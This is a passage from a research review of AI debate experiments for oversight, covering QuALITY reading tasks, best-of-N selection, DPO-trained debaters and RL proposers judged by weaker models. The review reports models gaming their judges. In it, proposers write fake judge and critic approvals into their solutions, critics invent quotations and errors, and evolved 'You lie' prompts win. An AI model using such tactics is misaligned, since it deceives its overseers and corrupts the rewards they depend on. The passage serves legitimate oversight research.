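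To compare persuasiveness with accuracy, they used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. Each debater wrote a single opening argument. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings, split equally among the datasets, and the team fitted ratings as in the QuALITY tournament.

All five debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the true answer. On the reading tasks, this advantage grew slightly with overall rating, and so did accuracy. On the tasks without hidden text, the advantage showed no clear trend, and the debaters hardly differed in rating or accuracy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggest that judges depend on the debaters when they can't see the article, but much less when they can work on the problem themselves. They call the overall result a weakly positive sign for debate and say that the QuALITY finding may not carry over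 well to other tasks.

Best-of-4 is the part of this experiment closest to training, because it changes how persuasive Gemini Pro 1.5 is without changing the model. It raised the rating but did not significantly raise accuracy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues count this as a mildly negative sign, since best-of-N is usually studied because it imitates training. However, the selection pressure was light, because they drew only four samples and asked the debater model itself to pick the most persuasive one, without using probabilities from the judge. Best-of-4 could easily produce a gain in accuracy too small to detect.

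Other features of the design could also hide a relation. Each debater gave only an opening argument and could not answer the other, so the experiment leaves out the exchange that is supposed to favor the truth. A separate test weakens this objection, since going from one round to three made no significant difference. The data are also limited. The 512 pairings give only about 50 for each pair of debaters, and any relation across the five debaters rests on five data points. The Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that judges favor models from their own family, in which case part of a debater's rating reflects its similarity to the judge.

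Panickssery, Sudhir and JacksonKaunismaa (2024) ran a similar test on grade-school arithmetic in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, published on the forum LessWrong. They generated 100 wrong answers with worked solutions, so each question became a choice between a right answer and a wrong one. Each of seven models debated all the others in a single turn before four judges, ranging from Llama2-7B to GPT-4o. Debate did slightly better than consultancy but did not consistently beat a judge working alone. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

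The judges again seemed to prefer models from their own family. GPT-3.5-Turbo sided most often with the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater, and Llama2-7B with the larger Llama2-13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama2-7B last among the debaters, while neither Llama judge did. A rating that depends this much on the judge is a poor measure of skill, and the noise could hide a real link between skill and accuracy. Still, Panickssery and colleagues and the Google DeepMind team got similar results with different models, which makes it less likely that either result is an accident.

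In the more recent *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate beat its baselines on code and logic tasks once the judge was capable enough. This held for three pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, including Claude Opus 4.6 debating before Opus 4.5. The disappointing results of 2024 may therefore be partly due to judges that could not follow the arguments. But comparing debate with its baselines tests only whether debate helps a judge, not whether more persuasive debaters help it more.

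### Selecting whole solutions

In the experiments above that compared persuasiveness with accuracy, researchers assigned the debaters their answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N to predict how training would affect a proposer's accuracy when the proposer writes its own solution and a critic attacks it.

For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of every solution. In some experiments it also wrote 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The proposer's win rate was the probability the judge gave to "yes". With rebuttals, each problem takes about 52,500 calls to the debater and costs roughly $500.

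The researchers first set how strongly the critic selects among its 50 critiques, and calculate each solution's expected win rate against that critic. The proposer then selects among its 50 solutions by those win rates. This method doesn't use the stock reply from the QuALITY experiments, because every solution is tested against real critiques before the proposer chooses one.

With a pool this large, the effect of selection can be calculated without drawing new samples. Rank the N solutions from worst (1) to best (N). If the proposer draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, it ends up with the solution ranked r with probability

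(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. In a pool of 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10, and 33% when n is 20. Raising n therefore increases the pressure smoothly, but it also makes the results noisier because they increasingly depend on a few solutions.

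Arcadia Alignment used 28 problems from three sources: LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), miniF2F (mathematical theorems to prove in the formal language Lean) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about patterns in colored grids). It chose problems that Sonnet 4.6 solved between 5% and 60% of the time, so that selection could improve the success rate.

When the proposer selected against the judge alone, its win rate rose on all three sources. Accuracy also rose on the grid puzzles, by about 20 percentage points, but it fell on the programming and Lean problems, where the judge gave its highest scores to wrong solutions that looked right. Choosing among 20 samples was enough to produce this judge hacking.

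Adding a critic countered the effect. On programming and Lean, the proposer's win rate fell and its accuracy rose. But having the critic select its most damaging critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy. An invented example with two solutions and three critiques of each shows how adding a critic can raise accuracy even though selecting the most damaging critiques may not.

| | Judge's score with no critic | Scores after each critique | Average | Lowest |
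|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Wrong solution | 0.90 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, the proposer picks the wrong solution. After the judge reads critiques, the correct solution scores higher, whether the critic is average or at its best. A stronger critic widens the gap, but the proposer picks whichever solution scores higher, so selecting critiques more stringently would matter only if it changed the order.

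A follow-up analysis posted with the Arcadia Alignment results supports this reading. It separates the benefit of averaging over many critiques, which gives a steadier score, from the benefit of searching through them for the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while searching had very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. The "unselected" critic's score in these experiments is already an average over 50 critiques. A training run that uses only one or two critiques of each solution would lose most of that steadiness, so the finding that a plain critic is enough may not apply there.

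Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and grid puzzles. On Lean, they lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, so they helped wrong proofs more than right ones. Longer debates also give the judge more text and the models more computation. To control for this, Arcadia Alignment replaced the critic with extra thinking by the proposer, up to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better than extra thinking on programming and grid puzzles, but worse on Lean.

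One published transcript shows what a persuasive critique can contain. In the problem, a walker starts at the center of a star-shaped network with N arms, each M steps long, and moves at random. The program has to compute the expected number of moves until the walker has visited every point. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example, and it was wrong. In one critique, the critic tested the formula on two arms of length one, calculated the answer as 6, which matched the formula, and found no error. The judge's probability that the solution was correct stayed at 59%. In another critique, the critic calculated the answer for the same case as 4 and declared the formula refuted, and the judge's probability dropped to zero.

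Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the true answer is 5. The walker needs one move to reach the first arm and one to return. From the center it then has an even chance of taking the right arm each time, so on average it makes one wrong turn, which takes two moves, before the final move, for a total of five. The formula does fail on this case, so the judge was right to reject it, but the judge was persuaded by a miscalculation. The same mistake would probably have looked just as convincing against a correct formula.

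A judge limited to one word can't redo such a sum. Arcadia Alignment used single-word verdicts because selection needs finely graded scores. If a judge reasons first and then votes five times, many solutions will tie at five out of five, leaving no way to choose between them. But training normally uses judges that reason, and these may be harder to fool. On the programming problems, the researchers also tried a judge that reasoned, estimating its scores from eight votes. It was more accurate when there was no critic, and the other results barely changed. They did not report this check for Lean, where the rebuttal did harm.

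The small number of problems is a tighter constraint. Only ten came from LiveCodeBench, and the effect of the critic's selection varied widely among them. It helped on five, where a search through the critiques could find a numerical counterexample, and hurt on one where even the best critique failed to find any. An average over ten such problems can easily be near zero, and the confidence intervals were too wide to distinguish a small benefit from none. A second set of 30 problems, chosen at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes solved, gave broadly similar results. The debaters also worked without private reasoning, to save money. Without it, the critic often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it.

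Selection also treats each problem separately. If some phrase or format fools the judge on every problem, best-of-N benefits from it only when the model happens to produce it, and selecting it doesn't make the model more likely to produce it again. Training would reward the model each time it used the trick, so the model would come to use it everywhere.

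## Training debaters on the judge's preferences in reading tasks

In 2023, a team at Anthropic became the first to train debaters for oversight, and it soon saw a trick of this kind spread. When arguing for the wrong answer, its debaters learned to begin by conceding that the other choice might seem right at first glance, then claim that the passage supported their own answer better. The judge favored this opening, so the debaters used it repeatedly.

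### Two early attempts

The Anthropic researchers trained a fine-tuned version of Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that rewarded behavior becomes more likely. For each QuALITY question, the model wrote one argument for each of the two answers, without seeing the opposing argument. The judge then scored each answer. The reward for the argument supporting the judge's preferred answer was the difference between the two scores, and the other argument received a penalty of the same size. The team trained on 1,586 questions and tested on 500 others.

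As planned, the team next trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers. The stock opening was also no longer a problem after this, perhaps because a judge trained on the correct answers can learn to associate the opening with the false side. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on the test questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, averaged over debaters from different stages of training. A second judge, trained the same way but shown only the questions and answers, stayed at about 67%.

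The gain came from training the judge on an answer key, and the tasks that debate is meant for have no answer key. Training did make the debaters more persuasive, as measured by Elo ratings, and best-of-N selection raised the ratings further. But for any one version of the judge, accuracy showed no strong trend as the debaters' ratings rose. The team suspected that the models were too weak to show one. Arnesen and colleagues describe this as the only earlier attempt to train debaters for oversight, and say it failed to find the trend.

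Arnesen, Rein and Michael, at New York University, then ran a preliminary experiment with 16 debaters built from two open models, Llama 2 and Mixtral. Each debate had a single turn. Verdicts were again more accurate when the debaters were more skilled, although the relation was noisy. But the trend looked almost the same in double consultancy, where the judge reads two cases that the model has learned to write without an opponent. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two protocols either (p = 0.38). Neither side can reply in a one-turn debate, so the judge sees the same kind of transcript in both protocols, and the team could not attribute the trend to debate.

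The preliminary work also showed that a debater could easily have exploited an untrained judge. When the researchers began and ended the false side's speech with a sentence restating the question and the false answer, GPT-4-Turbo's error rate rose by 10 percentage points. The trick stopped working after they fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, so they used this kind of judge in the main study.

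### How Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters

The main study used two-turn debates. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, in a version that can read a whole QuALITY story. The judge was the fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, which stayed frozen while the debaters trained. GPT-4-Turbo is far more capable than Llama-3-8B, so the debaters' only advantage was having the story.

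Llama-3-8B first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches from earlier debates. People had written 564 of them, and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 selection had written the rest. The model then practiced against itself, and the researchers used branching to compare different speeches in the same position:

1. The program picks one debater as the target. The target writes two alternative openings, and its opponent writes one.
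2. This creates two versions of the debate. In each, the target writes two alternative second speeches and the opponent writes one.
3. The judge reads the four finished transcripts and gives its confidence in the target's answer for each.
4. A second speech gets the judge's confidence in the one transcript that contains it. An opening gets the average of the two transcripts that contain it.

Suppose the first opening leads to transcripts with confidences of 0.70 and 0.60, and the second to 0.50 and 0.40. The openings then score the averages, 0.65 and 0.45. Each debate gives three training pairs, one of openings and two of second speeches, so two debates on each of 1,252 questions gave 7,512 pairs. Arnesen and colleagues trained on these and collected the same number from the improved model. They then went back to the model from the imitation stage and trained it on the whole set.

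The training method is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model using pairs of outputs and needs no separate reward model. Let x be the prompt, y₀ and y₁ the two speeches, π_θ the probability that the model in training gives to a speech, and π_ref the probability given by a frozen copy from before this stage. The model's implied preference for y₀ is

P_θ = σ( β [ log(π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) ] )

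where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. P_θ starts at one half and rises as the model becomes more likely to write y₀, and less likely to write y₁, than the frozen copy. The constant β, here 0.5, sets how far the model has to move to express a given preference.

Standard DPO knows only which speech was better and always pushes P_θ towards 1, even if the judge barely saw a difference. Arnesen and colleagues had the judge's confidence, r, in each speech, so they could set a target that depends on the size of the difference:

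P = σ( γ r(y₀) − γ r(y₁) )

loss = −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ)

They used γ = 7 for debate and added a small term that encourages the model to raise the probability of the better speech itself. Without this term, P_θ can rise just because the worse speech becomes less likely.

In the example, the openings differ by 0.20, so the target is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. The second speeches in the first branch differ by 0.10, which gives a target of 0.67. The loss is lowest when P_θ equals P, which happens when the difference in square brackets is γ(r(y₀) − r(y₁)) / β. For the openings that is 2.8, so the main part of the loss stops raising the odds of writing the better opening rather than the worse one once they reach e^2.8, or about 16, times their starting value. For the second speeches the factor is about four. A chance difference of half a percentage point in confidence therefore hardly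 changes the model. After one round of training, models trained on two other versions of the confidence-based target beat a standard DPO model in 71% and 67% of test matches, and both lost narrowly to the version described here.

Both speeches in a pair always defend the same answer. The model can learn to argue better for both true and false answers, but the training doesn't teach it to choose the true one.

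The consultants went through the same two stages, and their rewards were based on the judge's confidence when it read only their case. Ensembled and double consultancy used the same consultants and changed only how the judge read their arguments.

### What happened to accuracy

Arnesen and colleagues tested checkpoints (saved versions of the model) on 433 questions from the hard subset. Based on Elo ratings, the model that had only imitated speeches would win 31% of its matches against the average checkpoint, and the fully trained model would win 67%. The fully trained model won 82.5% of its direct matches against the imitation model. Judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher for the fully trained model than for the imitation model (p < 10⁻⁶).

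A four-point gain on 433 questions is about 17 verdicts. Even if training had corrected 17 verdicts and made no correct ones wrong, a simple test on one verdict per question would give a p-value of around 10⁻⁵. The reported p-value must draw on more data, probably from several checkpoints or from repeated debates on each question. It is good evidence that accuracy changed on these questions, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary if someone trained the debaters again. It is somewhat reassuring that accuracy also grew with skill for a separate model that the team trained for one-turn debates.

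The consultants became more persuasive too. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before preference training and about 50% afterwards, yet it became no more accurate. The limit on consultancy accuracy described earlier can't explain this, because it doesn't restrict accuracy when consultants win half the time. The judge probably came to believe truthful and untruthful consultants more often by the same amount, which left its accuracy unchanged. If accuracy stayed at 68%, the study's average for single consultancy, the same equations give a rise from 54% to 68% in how often the judge believed truthful consultants, and from 18% to 32% for untruthful ones.

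The table gives the judge's average accuracy across all checkpoints. Arnesen and colleagues split the questions by difficulty by having the imitation-trained debater choose which answer to defend. They counted a question as easy if the debater chose the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time.

| Protocol | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
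| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate's small lead over double consultancy comes almost entirely from the hard questions, which the debater would have answered wrongly every time. A judge who read the debater's arguments for both sides still answered about two-thirds of them correctly. Judge accuracy also rose with debater skill on both easy and hard questions. The rise on hard questions is some reason to expect debate to help with questions the debater itself gets wrong.

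These are all gains for the judge. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a co-author of the study, said that the supervisor had become more accurate but that the goal is to train models to be accurate. A developer could use the better verdicts to train another model that chooses its own answers, but the experiment did not include that step.

### Evidence and comparison, but not refutation

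The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words than the imitation model, which probably gave the judge more evidence. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer words than it had at the start of training, although this figure varied so much that the drop was barely significant. 98% of the material the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the presence of an opponent explains the difference between debaters and consultants. Repeating a claim or asserting it without support may persuade a judge who reads nothing else, but it looks weak next to a speech with better evidence. Debaters therefore get less reward for it, while consultants face no competing speech. The Anthropic experiment fits this account in one respect. Its debaters quoted about the same amount throughout training, and the judge did not become clearly more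 accurate as they improved. This is at most a hint, because the two experiments differ in many other ways and quoting more does not necessarily mean choosing better quotations.

There is little evidence here that refutation helps, though in theory it is the main reason debate works. Of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate, four points come from averaging the judge's view of two separate cases, and another three from letting the judge read the cases side by side. The consultants can't answer each other in either version. The remaining two points come from everything else about debate, including what the debaters learned from having an opponent.

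The one-turn experiment can separate the effect of training from the effect of debaters replying to each other. A one-turn debate and a one-turn double consultancy look the same to the judge, so any difference must come from training. The two sets of models started at the same level, but from the halfway point of training, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with every consultancy checkpoint. The difference was significant for all but the final consultancy checkpoint. Training against an opponent therefore seems to produce more useful speeches even when the debaters can't respond to each other. Letting them respond didn't measurably help, since the judge was as accurate with one-turn debates as with two-turn debates.

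This could mean that an 8-billion-parameter model is bad at rebuttals, or that the judge ignores good ones. The judge's training may have contributed, because part of its data paired first-round speeches with the verdicts people gave after the third round, which would teach it to decide from openings. Whatever the cause, the study supports a weaker claim than the original theory's, namely that a judge does better when two sides compete to supply evidence. That competition may help little when the evidence for a lie looks as good as the evidence for the truth until somebody explains the flaw in the lie's evidence.

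### A judge that played no part in training

If debaters had learned only the quirks of the fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, their skill shouldn't carry over to another judge. Arnesen and colleagues therefore gave the speeches to GPT-4o, which they had not fine-tuned, and compared win rates under the two judges. The correlation was 0.51 for consultants and 0.98 for debaters, so debater checkpoints that did well with one judge also did well with the other.

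They take this as a sign that debaters learned generally useful ways to argue, while consultants partly learned what happens to work on one judge. The consultants' repetitiveness supports that reading. But the comparison is not quite even. The consultants' win rates ranged only from 36% to about 50%, which makes the correlation more sensitive to noise. GPT-4o also hadn't had the training that stopped GPT-4-Turbo from agreeing too readily with a lone speaker, and this affects consultancy much more than debate.

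The correlation of 0.98 measures how closely the two judges agree on the ranking and relative spacing of the checkpoints. It would be just as high if GPT-4o responded half as strongly to the same improvements. Both judges come from OpenAI and may share some weaknesses, so the result is weaker evidence about manipulation that works on language models in general.

### Why so much winning bought so little accuracy

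The model beat its earlier self 82.5% of the time, but the judge's accuracy rose by only four points. This is partly because of how the study counts wins, with each match combining two debates in which the models swap sides. Suppose the judge gives the true side 70% when a model debates its copy, and a slightly better model gets 10 points more than the original would on either side. Against the original, the better model scores 80% with the true answer and 40% with the false one, for an average of 60%. If every question went this way, it would win all its matches but only half of its individual debates, and the judge would be right in every debate.

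Small differences in skill can therefore produce lopsided match results. The win rates of 31% and 67% correspond to Elo ratings about 262 points apart, but these ratings are for pairs of debates. They can't be used in the earlier formula that predicts accuracy from the correct-side advantage, because that formula describes single debates. The gap in single debates was probably smaller, but we can't calculate by how much from the published win rates.

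We can still use the formula in reverse to calculate the correct-side advantage from accuracy. Suppose accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, a four-percentage-point gain centered on the study's average. The correct-side advantage would then have grown from about 191 to about 230 points, so training would have given the true side about 39 points more than it gave the false side. Everything else the model learned would have helped both sides equally and canceled out when it debated its copy.

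The training data make this likely. Arnesen and colleagues drew the preference pairs from both sides, and each pair trains the model to defend one fixed answer more persuasively, so the model gets as much practice defending false answers as true ones. The true side can gain more from training only because the story contains more support for it, for example when a debater that searches harder for quotations finds better ones for the true answer. QuALITY's writers and annotators chose tempting wrong answers, which limits how often that happens.

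The models may also have limited the gain. A debater that picks the right answer only 66% of the time will probably miss some decisive passages, however well it argues. The judge was trained on human verdicts, roughly one in ten of which may have been wrong. With a stronger debater or a better judge, the same training might produce a larger gain. Arnesen and colleagues see signs that further training would raise accuracy more, but results from one small model trained for two rounds can't show how far the trend would continue.

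### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on reading tasks. In a summary of debate training published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues list it beside two newer studies, both on mathematics. Kenton and colleagues, who ran one of these, point out how much their design differs from the earlier one. Their models write their own solutions instead of defending assigned answers, and the study mainly tests whether those solutions improve rather than whether the judge does.

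*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test. It also used the QuALITY questions, but evolved the debaters' prompts instead of training the model's weights. Models from the Qwen 2.5 family debated using 35 short initial prompts, grouped into seven families such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, the worse half of every family was dropped and a language model wrote variations on the rest. The judge's verdicts were the only measure of a prompt's success.

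With the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters, a prompt's Elo rating had a correlation of 0.892 with the judge's accuracy on new questions. This agrees with the result from New York University but adds less support than such a high correlation normally would, partly because the run used only 10 questions. The correlation also includes a control family of deliberately inept prompts, for which the researchers kept the worst performers, so it may partly reflect the difference between competent and hopeless debating. The wrong answers were also easier to beat, because Reedi and colleagues used whichever option followed the correct one in the dataset instead of the most tempting distractor.

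They also ran a version of the tournament that rewarded pairs of prompts for helping the judge find the correct answer. Those prompts often did better on the training questions, but the ones evolved for persuasion frequently matched or beat them on new questions. The paper mainly claims that evolving prompts for persuasion narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, by up to 13.94 percentage points. A narrow gap can come from a low training score as well as a high test score. The advantage was clearest with few training questions. With the 32-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, the prompts evolved for truth had a slightly smaller gap.

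In a run on 100 questions, again with the smallest model, prompts based on rationality led for most of the 20 generations. The deception family, whose original prompts included "You lie" and "You invent data", overtook them in the last two. The published correlation comes from the 10-question run, so it doesn't show whether accuracy held up when deception took the lead. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not optimize for persuasion alone, because doing so can reward deceptive strategies.

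## Reinforcement learning against a weaker judge

The proposer that Kenton and colleagues trained writes its own solutions to mathematics problems. Unlike the debaters in the reading experiments, it can win more votes by giving better answers, so its reward can rise either because it solves more problems or because it makes wrong solutions look right. The researchers checked the solutions against the answer key to find out which had happened.

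Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because only the solution matters after training. They still consider the protocol to be working if the solutions are correct.

### How the training works

The model being trained is in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. Half are used for training and half for validation. The judge solves about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The proposer starts slightly below that and soon overtakes it, so the judge has less capacity to learn but is not weaker at the start of training.

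Both players reason in private before writing the text that the judge sees. For each problem, the program picks one of the two turns to train:

1. If it picks the proposer's turn, the model writes several solutions to the problem. Each solution gets one critique, and the judge votes on each exchange. Training makes the solutions that won more votes more likely.
2. If it picks the critic's turn, the model writes one solution and then several critiques of it. Training favors the critiques that cost the proposer the most votes.

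In the second case, all the critiques attack the same solution. The best critique of a wrong solution will often be the one that finds the mistake, but a critique of a correct solution can only gain votes by misleading the judge. Once the proposer has improved, roughly three quarters of the solutions are correct, so the critic mostly practices arguing against correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with two other ways of training the proposer. In one, it faced the same judge with no critic. In the other, known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, it got a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

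### Accuracy with and without a critic

Without a critic, the proposer won more and more votes as training went on. Its accuracy soon peaked and then fell, while the judge's MCC, a measure of how well it tells correct solutions from wrong ones, declined steadily. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC took much longer to decline, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
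|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

From these peaks, the performance gap recovered is:

PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The gain is about two extra correct solutions per hundred problems, which is smaller than the percentage suggests. Kenton and colleagues call it modest and put more weight on accuracy having lasted. Comparing peaks favors the proposer without a critic, because a developer without an answer key would probably train past its peak, whereas the stopping point matters much less with a critic.

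The proposer without a critic became both more persuasive and more accurate early in training, but the two measures diverged later. A researcher who tested only early checkpoints would have found a positive correlation and might have expected it to continue.

### What the players learned

The proposer without a critic learned to write the judge's verdict into its own solutions, in comments that appeared to come from the judge or from an opposing critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also took shortcuts, used an authoritative tone, and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed.

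In one published example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile, in order, during the day, and the secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and is typed first. Under that assumption, each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2^7 = 128 orders.

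But letter 9 may already be typed, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 1 places in the order for letter 9, plus the case where it is already typed. Summing k + 2 over all possible sets of remaining letters gives 704. The proposer's text included an imaginary critic who "can't find flaws", an imaginary judge who found the logic clean, and the words "Easy win." The real judge called the reasoning sound and accepted 128.

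The judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, even though its weights never changed. The proposer had apparently learned to write solutions that led the judge to check less.

With a critic present, the proposer did not develop the impersonation habit, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared problems flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it had not justified, and these objections convinced the judge. The critic also learned to nitpick, for instance by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Nitpicking sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

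In one example, the critic did what the designers hoped for. The proposer had to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a lower bound for a sum and assumed that the sum could reach it. In under 100 words, the critic correctly replied that at this bound the relevant cubic equation has one real root instead of the three that the problem requires. The proposer's answer was about 15.86, while the true minimum is about 15.97. The judge confirmed the flaw and ruled against the proposer without finding the true minimum itself.

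In another example, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and the critic accused it of contradicting its own rule for geometric sequences. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. Kenton and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how often the judge got such cases right.

The critic's default instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but the reward eventually overrode the instruction to be honest. By late in training, the critic rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic instructed to present the strongest case against every solution.

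Kenton and colleagues also found that persuasive skills carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skills did. When the judge set the reward, proposers earned almost as much on validation problems as on training problems. The gap was much larger when the answer key set the reward, and it widened when they trained on a fifth of the data. They attribute this to judges making the same kinds of error on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. For example, a proposer can impersonate the judge in any solution, but knowing how to count the secretary's letters helps with few other problems.

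### Why the critic needs a word limit

These results depend on a word limit. In preliminary experiments without one, the critic's text grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. This makes sense because the proposer learns by comparing solutions to the same problem. If the judge rejects all of them, the reward no longer favors correct solutions.

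The team therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 visible words, with a larger penalty the further it went over, but did not limit its private reasoning. Training and peak accuracy were similar under all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players, which considerably qualifies the paper's title. In theory, debate relies on the opponent to expose manipulation. Here the opponent did curb the proposer's manipulation, but the researchers themselves had to curb manipulation by the opponent.

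A developer without an answer key could at least notice that the critic was winning nearly every debate, and lower the word limit until that stopped. The developer would find it harder to tell whether the limit had become too strict. A critic with 100 words can state that a sum cannot reach its supposed minimum, but may not have room to explain a subtle error that runs through several steps. The limit also removes only manipulation that needs space, since a short critique can still contain a false claim or a confident tone.

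The critic also moves second, so it can adapt its attack to the proposer's solution, while the proposer must write a solution that will survive whatever the critic says. Kenton and colleagues see some benefit in this, because the proposer has to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution.

Kenton and colleagues ran another experiment to test whether the critic's critiques were weak because it lacked ability. They froze the proposer and used the answer key to train only the critic. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as correct or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. So the critic could learn to recognize more errors than it could get the judge to accept. They suggest that the judge may be too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy for the critic to learn from.

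The judge rules only on the final answer, which makes this harder. Even if a critic proves that one step is invalid, the answer could still be correct, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

### A weaker judge and an extra turn

The judge solves 67% of the problems alone, so it can check a good deal without the debaters' help. To make it rely on them more, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. They then compared a proposer alone, a proposer with a critic, and the same pair with a written rebuttal from the proposer after the critique.

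The judge's MCC held up best with the rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with the proposer alone. Validation accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the proposer trained against the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained with a critic against the standard judge. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but declined at a similar rate, so Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the standard judge, perhaps because the critic alone already kept that judge's verdicts reliable.

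Accuracy improved, but the debaters behaved worse. When arguing to the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, often in bold type or capital letters. Its valid criticisms were almost all about copying mistakes. The proposer's rebuttals also used capital letters and made accusations against the critic.

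A false quotation from a solution should be easy to expose, since the judge can search the solution for the quoted words. In the hidden-text experiments, a program checked quotations. Here no program did, and the judge, restricted to 50 words, seems not to have checked them reliably. The proposer could use its rebuttal to correct the critic's claims. In one published debate, the proposer had correctly solved x^y = y^x, and the critic urged the judge to examine a derivative without identifying an error in it. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and explained how it had used the result, and the judge ruled in the proposer's favor.

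With a rebuttal, the judge again seemed to attend to mathematical details, although its responses were much shorter than the standard judge's. This fits the idea that more debate can make up for a weaker judge. But the experiment didn't control for the extra text, for instance by letting the proposer use the same space without an opponent.

### Players told to mislead

Debate might fail if training starts with a model that tends to deceive the judge. As a mild test of this, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Early in training it followed this instruction, though not always skillfully, and one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

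During training, the proposer came to ignore the instruction to deceive and reached roughly the same peak accuracy as with normal instructions. This happened with either judge, with or without a critic. After that peak, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer when there was a critic, as before. Kenton and colleagues think the proposer abandoned deception because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

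The result shows that judge approval rewarded correct solutions more than deliberately wrong ones at the start of training, but not that training would remove a deceptive tendency built into the model's weights. A model that deceives only because a prompt tells it to can easily learn to ignore the prompt when correct solutions earn more reward, since it has no built-in tendency for training to overcome.

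With the weakened judge and no critic, the misleading prompt even delayed hacking. The proposer spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the prompt. By then its rewards were high, so it had less to gain from fooling the judge.

The team also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. Throughout training, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing them. Yet the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate, so a critic can evidently lie a great deal without ruining the proposer's training. The same result appeared in an experiment with open models, described below.

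### How much of the benefit comes from the critic?

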